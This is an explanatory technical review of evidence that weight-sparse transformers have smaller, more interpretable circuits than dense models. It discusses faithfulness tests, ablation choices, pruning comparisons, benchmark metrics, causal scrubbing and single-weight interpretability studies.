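Gao and colleagues' main result is that circuits in a sparse model have about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss (the loss on ordinary Python code). This holds at every task loss they tried.

For a fair comparison of circuit sizes, both the pretraining loss and the task loss have to be equal. A model can have small circuits because it has learned less. When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of non-zero weights without changing the model's total size, circuits became smaller, but the pretraining loss rose. If they had compared a sparse model with a better dense one, some of the difference in circuit size would have come from the difference in ability. The task loss matters because a circuit that is allowed more mistakes needs fewer parts.

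Two models with the same pretraining loss could still differ in how well they do the 20 tasks, though there is some evidence against a large difference. The tokens that are hard for dense models are mostly hard for sparse models too, and token difficulty correlates about as strongly between the two types as between two dense models trained from different random starts.

The length of training can also affect circuit size. More training data lowered the sparse models' pretraining loss but generally made their circuits larger. In dense language models, however, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that the circuit that matches a verb to a singular or plural subject needed fewer and fewer neurons at the subject until about halfway through training, while performance stayed constant.

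Making the sparse models wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves the trade-off between capability and circuit size. The pretraining loss falls and the circuits get smaller. The weights can go in more places, and each neuron has fewer of them.

This has worked only for small models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip, and models with scattered non-zero weights make poor use of them. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still call it a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

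In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

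This partly confirms the main result on a different kind of text and shows how much the count depends on the procedure. Drori replaced removed activations with zero instead of their average, which usually gave much smaller circuits. Matching a pronoun to a name took about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages. Drori also argues that many of these circuits do not reflect how the full model works, and warns against judging methods only by circuit size and task loss.

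### Edges, nodes and larger units

Gao and colleagues' search minimizes the number of nodes, but their main result counts edges. Suppose a circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them. In a dense model, every channel connects to every neuron, so there are 100 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model has non-zero weights from only three of the channels, there are 30 edges. The sparse circuit has fewer weights to check, but just as many neurons and channels to understand. A 16-fold difference in edges could therefore come with a much smaller difference in nodes.

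In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found a case where only the number of edges decreased. Zhang pruned 70 or 90 percent of the weights in an ordinarily trained vision transformer, then retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang then learned a mask to find the nodes needed to reproduce the model's decisions about that class. In the table, the modularity gap is how far the n-cut of the weights is below the average n-cut of shuffled copies. Zhang retrained the pruned models in the table on labelled images.

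| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size, share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 15.8% |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 15.8% |

The circuits in the models pruned by 70 and 90 percent contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, which is roughly the reduction expected from deleting that share of the weights everywhere (3.3 and 10 times). The circuits contained slightly more nodes, and circuits for different classes shared as many of their nodes as in the dense model, or slightly more. Pruning therefore made the weights more modular without making the decisions simpler or more separate.

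Zhang suggests that a network can organize its computation around sparse weights if it trains with them, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation already in place. Drori's results fit this explanation, because the models in that work trained with sparse weights and had fewer nodes in most comparisons. A direct test would be to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

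Zhang also compares circuits differently from Gao and colleagues. Each circuit has to reproduce its model's decisions, including the mistakes, and Zhang trims the circuits until they all do this equally well. The same penalty on nodes produced different levels of agreement for different models, and a circuit can be made smaller by letting it agree less with its model.

The size of a circuit depends just as much on what counts as a node. If whole attention heads and layers counted as nodes, the string-closing circuit would have two. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, on choosing verb forms that match the subject. They looked for nodes either among a multilayer perceptron's neurons or in the output that the neurons jointly write to the residual stream. Circuits made of neurons were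 about 100 times smaller.

Earlier studies had used the output as the baseline for SAE features, which made the features look much better. Arora and colleagues used a better method for ranking neurons and found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, about the same number as the features in an SAE circuit. So dense models can have fairly small circuits too, at least for simple grammar.

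Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' 12 nodes, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately for each token position and leave the attention layers' parts out of these circuits. More importantly, a neuron with five unrelated meanings adds one node to the circuit size, the same as a neuron with a single meaning. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes in the string-closing circuit had one meaning across all the training text.

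Some choices change the count without changing which model has the smaller circuit. Gao and colleagues count a query and its key as two nodes, and say that in retrospect they should have tied them together. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested this choice in models trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. They ranked several training conditions by circuit size, and the order was the same under both ways of counting at every loss limit they tried. The order held even though the overlap between the groups of connections used by the circuits of dense and sparse models was sometimes close to chance.

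### Measuring faithfulness at many sizes

A single target such as 0.15 is somewhat arbitrary, so many researchers plot how well circuits of different sizes do. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, turn this curve into two numbers. They start from a measure *m* of how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

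f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If *m* is 4 for the full network, 0 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

For each method of finding circuits, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better:

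CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where *k* runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of edges in the circuit. The two can disagree because a circuit can do better than the full network if it leaves out parts that favour the wrong answer. Here are two invented methods, with straight lines between the points:

| Share of edges | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
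| 10% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| CPR | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| CMD | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Method B has the better CPR, while method A has the better CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including undesirable behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out a weakness of CMD even for that purpose. A method that correctly finds parts that hurt performance will include them in its circuits, which lowers the circuits' faithfulness and so worsens the method's CMD.

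Mueller and colleagues compare circuits made of different units by converting them all into edges. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, and 1 percent of a layer's neurons counts as 1 percent of each of that layer's outgoing edges. This makes it hard for circuits made of whole nodes to score well. On a task where GPT-2 small must identify which of two people received something, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. One method for ranking parts scored 0.03 when applied to edges and 0.27 with nodes.

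Both areas are better for ranking search methods than for judging whether a model has circuits small enough to read. Circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges take up only 1 percent of the horizontal axis. If one method reaches perfect faithfulness with 0.1 percent of the edges and another needs 1 percent, their CMDs differ by at most about 0.01, but the second circuit would take ten times as much work to check by hand. A plot of loss or faithfulness against circuit size, like those of Gao and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, shows this difference.

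### Sparse circuits from dense models

Because sparse training takes a lot of compute, researchers have tried to get similar circuits from models that already exist. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that records the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second example, about the ends of lines of code, worked less well. These results suggest that the models' representations can correspond, but two cases are too few to show how often they do.

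Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model from scratch. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a new unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. They did this for all 48 attention and perceptron matrices in GPT-2 small, then trained the non-zero values some more. For comparison, they used Gao and colleagues' method to train a sparse model with the same number of non-zero weights.

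| | Factorized GPT-2 | Model trained with sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Text used | 21 million tokens | 2,884 million tokens |
| Loss on ordinary text | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The text counted for the factorized model excludes GPT-2's original training data, but someone studying an existing model doesn't have to repeat that training. On two of four tasks, the factorized and sparse-trained models' circuits needed similar numbers of edges. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt performance or even improved it, whereas ablating the factorized model's circuits hurt performance on all four.

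Yan and colleagues therefore offer a way to get small circuits with much less compute, but their results are weaker evidence that these circuits are better. A model that could hardly do a task before would also show little damage. They also trained their sparse model on far less text than the 35 billion tokens in Gao and colleagues' dataset.

### Interpreting one weight at a time

A model could have small circuits for 20 simple tasks and still be hard to understand otherwise. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse models without choosing any tasks. They set one non-zero weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text this changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote a short rule, as a Python function, for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current word is "import"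 or "from".

To check a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. To count as interpretable, a weight had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance in the first test and at most 25 percent in the second. To exclude rules that apply almost everywhere, they required each rule to cover no more than half of the text. The weight also had to pass reliably on ten samples of text that the language model had not seen.

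| Model | Interpretable non-zero weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, and not only on tasks that researchers selected. Still, at least 85 percent of the non-zero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules could not express. The rules mostly check a word and its immediate neighbours, so they would miss a weight that matters only inside an open string.

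## Checking that a small circuit is the real mechanism

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the full network uses. The search for a circuit deletes most of the network and keeps whatever still gives the right answers, so it can find parts that do the task only when the rest is removed.

Drori tested whether a small circuit is evidence of a real mechanism by searching for one on a task that no model would have learned. In the ordinary version of the task, the model reads a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" and continues with "he" or "she". In the altered version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, so a 30-node circuit is weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for the task. Circuit size did distinguish the two versions,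 since the ordinary one needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

Some of the circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In one model, an attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. This still works because the values it copies are close to zero except on names. In another circuit, a node that is positive on male names in the full model is negative on female names after pruning.

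The clearest failure came from sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model must have relied mainly on the first name, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those circuits used the wrong rule, because they gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

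Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, and thinks that using their averages instead might have given more faithful circuits. The results are therefore a reason for caution about this kind of search, but they don't directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits.

### What replaces the rest of the network

In activation patching, researchers replace activations outside the circuit with those from a paired prompt that has a different answer. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that this made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits left out necessary steps. For example, in the task of choosing between ".add" and "+=", both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. A part that copies the name has the same activation in both, so patching doesn't change it and the search can leave it out of the circuit. Replacing that activation with its average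 over the training text removes the name, so the search has to keep the part.

Averages can still make a circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose a model has to choose between two equally common continuations, and its lead is the score it gives the right one minus the score it gives the wrong one. The full model has a lead of 6, of which the circuit supplies 2 and other parts supply 4. If the other parts favour neither continuation on average, the tests give these results:

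| Test | Lead | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6 | 0.002 |
| Circuit, everything else at its average | 2 | 0.13 |
| Circuit, everything else from a random prompt | 6 or −2 | 1.06 |
| Full model with only the circuit at its average | 4 | 0.02 |

The circuit meets the target loss of 0.15 when every other part of the model is set to its average activation, although it supplies only a third of the correct answer's lead. When the other parts instead take their activations from a random prompt, they push towards the wrong answer half the time and outweigh the circuit. The last row shows that the model works almost as well without the circuit, which is another reason for caution.

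### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses random replacement to test a whole explanation. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The test then replaces activations in every way the explanation implies should be harmless. If the explanation is right, performance should stay about the same.

In the original example, a model receives three numbers and judges whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C doesn't matter. There are two kinds of replacement:

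- An activation can come from any input on which the matching step has the same result. With the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- An activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as C's, can come from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output, repeatedly making both kinds of replacement at once. In the string-closing circuit, it would replace the activation that indicates a double quotation mark with its value from another double-quoted string, and replace the activations of nodes outside the circuit with values from unrelated code.

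Redwood Research prefers random activations because they keep a part's usual range of values and break only the link to the current input. Zeros and averages can give later parts values they never normally receive, and they remove variation that the network may depend on. Even causal scrubbing can't rule out every wrong explanation, because it checks whether a part groups inputs as the researcher proposed, not whether the part represents what the researcher thinks it does.

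Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Only some tasks meet the first requirement, that activations with the same meaning be interchangeable. The second requirement, even on its own, was much harder to satisfy than their own test. They defend using averages by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, which would make circuits look larger.

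That argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but weaker for one found by a search, which tries many combinations and keeps those in which the unusual activations happen to help. A commenter on Drori's post similarly argues that in a large network, one can choose nodes to remove whose effects cancel in just the way needed to produce the right answer. The commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to remove in order to maximize the loss. The adversary has to use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

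### Deleting only the circuit

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Task performance collapsed, and deleting larger circuits made it slightly worse. This is good evidence that the circuits contain parts the full model needs. It also makes the situation in the example above unlikely, since deleting that circuit would have left the loss at 0.02.

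The reverse test does not show that the parts do the same job in the full model as in the circuit. For example, a pruned circuit that does not use an attention pattern could still contain nodes the full model depends on. Damage to one task also does not show that the circuit is specific to that task. Showing this would require testing other tasks too, as in a double dissociation.

Predicting a model's mistakes is a stronger test of an explanation. Because the bracket-counting circuit works by averaging, extra open brackets earlier in the text should make a list look more deeply nested than it is. Gao and colleagues put unmatched brackets in a code comment before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. A very long nested list should also dilute the signal. The unpruned model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the errors tracked the activation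 of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which could mean that they use a similar method or that long lists are hard for other reasons.

### How much the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept circuits fixed and varied how they tested them. Their main example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues found by hand. The task is to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The faithfulness score measures how strongly the circuit favors "Mary" over "John", as a percentage of how strongly the full model does.

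The original score was 87 percent. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100 percent or below zero:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Use activations from other prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every word, not only where the circuit allows it | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
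| Average the percentages instead of the leads | Much higher |

The last change matters because prompts where the full model has a small lead can dominate an average of percentages. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's leads total 4, which is 89 percent of the full model's total of 4.5. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 200, gives 138 percent instead.

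Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

They argue that often no single ablation method is correct, because the choice of method helps define the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer whose true mechanism is known because it was compiled from a set of instructions. It computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing that connection's activations with those from another input preserves them, and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Replacing the activations with zeros erases the positions, so the connection then has to be part of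 the circuit. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined it using the same kind of ablation as the search.

Gao and colleagues used the same method for sparse and dense models, so a different method might change all the circuit sizes without changing which models have smaller circuits. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain, because changing only the replacement value in Drori's pronoun task changed circuit size about tenfold.

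### Rescaling the parts that remain

Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether rescaling a circuit's final outputs is justified in general. If a circuit scores the correct answer only 0.2 above the wrong one on every prompt, its loss is 0.60, close to the 0.69 for guessing. Multiplying its outputs by 10 raises that lead to 2 and reduces the loss to 0.13. The circuit then passes, although it supplied very little of the full model's confidence. Rescaling doesn't help a circuit that often favours the wrong answer, because it makes those mistakes worse.

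The network can do something similar on its own through layer normalization, which divides activations by their overall size. Pruning reduces that size, so normalization amplifies whatever remains. Drori prevented this by saving the divisors from the full model and using them in the circuit. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Their predictions on the same-gender prompts improved in a larger model but got worse in a smaller one, so this correction does not reliably make circuits faithful.

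Rescaling a node inside the circuit can hide superposition. Suppose two nodes both carry a concept *X*, mixed with another concept *Y*:

n₁ = X/2 + Y and n₂ = X/2 − Y

Suppose two nodes compute n₁ = *X*/2 + *Y* and n₂ = *X*/2 − *Y*, and the next layer adds them to get *X*. If *Y* never occurs in the task's prompts, one can delete n₂, double n₁ and still get *X* on those prompts. The circuit now has one node that seems to represent a single concept, but on text where *Y* does occur, the circuit gives *X* + 2*Y*. Unlike the rescaling that lowers an n-cut, this edit changes what the network computes.

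Gao and colleagues rescaled two nodes by hand to get the seven-node version of the bracket-counting circuit, and they checked whether this simplification misrepresented the mechanism. In one case, two attention layers wrote similar signals to the same channel. When the researchers replaced the second signal with a linear function of the first, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the second signal to zero. The second layer therefore seems mostly redundant and the simplification is probably fair, although the seven nodes still describe a simplified version of the model's mechanism.

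### Whether the dense model had a fair search

A large circuit in a dense model could mean that the computation is spread out, or that the search missed a smaller circuit. Gao and colleagues searched equally hard in sparse and dense models, but dense models may be harder to search, so the same effort could still miss smaller circuits in them.

The search also removes only nodes, so a dense circuit can keep many edges that contribute almost nothing. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. This would probably shrink the dense circuits more, which could reduce the 16-fold difference.

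Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits with a better ranking method, which suggests that weak searches have made the circuits in dense models look larger than they are. But their circuits come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to correct the 16-fold figure. Increasing the search effort until the dense circuits stop shrinking could give a better estimate. Another check would be to build a circuit of known size into a dense model and see whether the search finds it.

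### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect search may find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time when run alone. The researchers then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

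The median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. These are undercounts, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

The totals somewhat overstate the problem. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so many probably differ only by a connection that has no effect. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so many different explanations can fit them. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, up to about four gates, so networks with little spare capacity may be less ambiguous. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

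Circuit size can still be a meaningful score when several circuits have the same size, but it then measures how few parts can do the task, not how many the network uses. Wider networks may also give a search more chances to find a small circuit by luck. This could explain some of the improvement that Gao and colleagues saw when they widened their sparse models, though nobody has measured how much.

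In large models, where testing every circuit is impossible, researchers can repeat the search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the input data or search settings gave very different circuits. They recommend routinely reporting how stable a circuit is. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data used to find it. Stability alone doesn't prove that a circuit is faithful, because a search could return the same wrong circuit every time.

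### When smaller circuits are harder to describe

An ideal node might be either on or off, so that saying when it is on would describe it completely. Gao and colleagues tested how close their circuits came to this ideal by restricting each node to two values, one for activations below a threshold and one for those above it. All the circuits had the same task loss before this change, so the loss afterwards measured how much information the exact activations had carried.

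Many circuits still worked, but the results were noisy and partly disagreed with those for circuit size. For models of the same total size, keeping fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but generally made their nodes harder to reduce to two values. This may be because each part of a smaller circuit has to carry more information. Making the model wider without adding non-zero weights improved both measures.

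A node that needs more than two values can still be easy to interpret. One node in the bracket-counting circuit has three clear levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. But an explanation of the node has to account for the levels as well as for when it is active, and circuit size doesn't measure that extra work.

### What the single-weight test counts

Testing one weight at a time avoids some of these problems because the rest of the network stays intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reported that 15.0 percent of the weights they tested passed in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m. They tested a random sample of non-zero weights from the multilayer perceptron layers, so these rates don't measure how much of a model's behaviour, or how many of its circuits, have been explained.

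Requiring each rule to work reliably on ten new samples of text, rather than one, greatly changed the success rates. With one sample, the rates were 35.3 percent for the sparse model and 5.0 percent for Pythia-70m, which is dense. When the researchers changed the sample, 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with 47 percent in Pythia-70m, so many of the dense model's apparent successes were luck.

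The rates also depend on which tokens the rules can use and which language model writes them. On a scale where 0.75 is a pass and 1 is perfect, one weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when a rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the preceding eight. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed the same.

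Examining single weights can also reveal complexity that counting nodes misses. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model would count as a single node in a circuit, and it seems to detect numbers. But its nine incoming weights matter for different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits. The test is limited, though, because a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

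### What to report with a circuit's size

A paper that makes a claim about circuit size should at least report the models' losses, the task loss, the replacement value and what counts as a node or edge, as Gao and colleagues do. The table lists further checks that would show whether the circuits are faithful and whether the difference in size depends on the search.

| Check | Reported for the 16-fold result? |
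|---|---|
| Loss after deleting only the circuit | Yes |
| Predictions about the full model on new kinds of input | For the bracket-counting circuit |
| Circuit sizes with random activations in place of averages | No |
| Circuit size on a nonsense task of the same form | No |
| Size and overlap of circuits from repeated searches | No |
| Circuit sizes without rescaled outputs, and with normalization held fixed | No |
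| Circuit sizes after pruning edges directly in both models | No |

Drori suggests first choosing a measure of faithfulness, then changing the search to find circuits that score well on it, and only then comparing sparse and dense models again. If the sparse models' circuits were still much smaller, that would be far better evidence that sparse training simplifies the model's own mechanisms.
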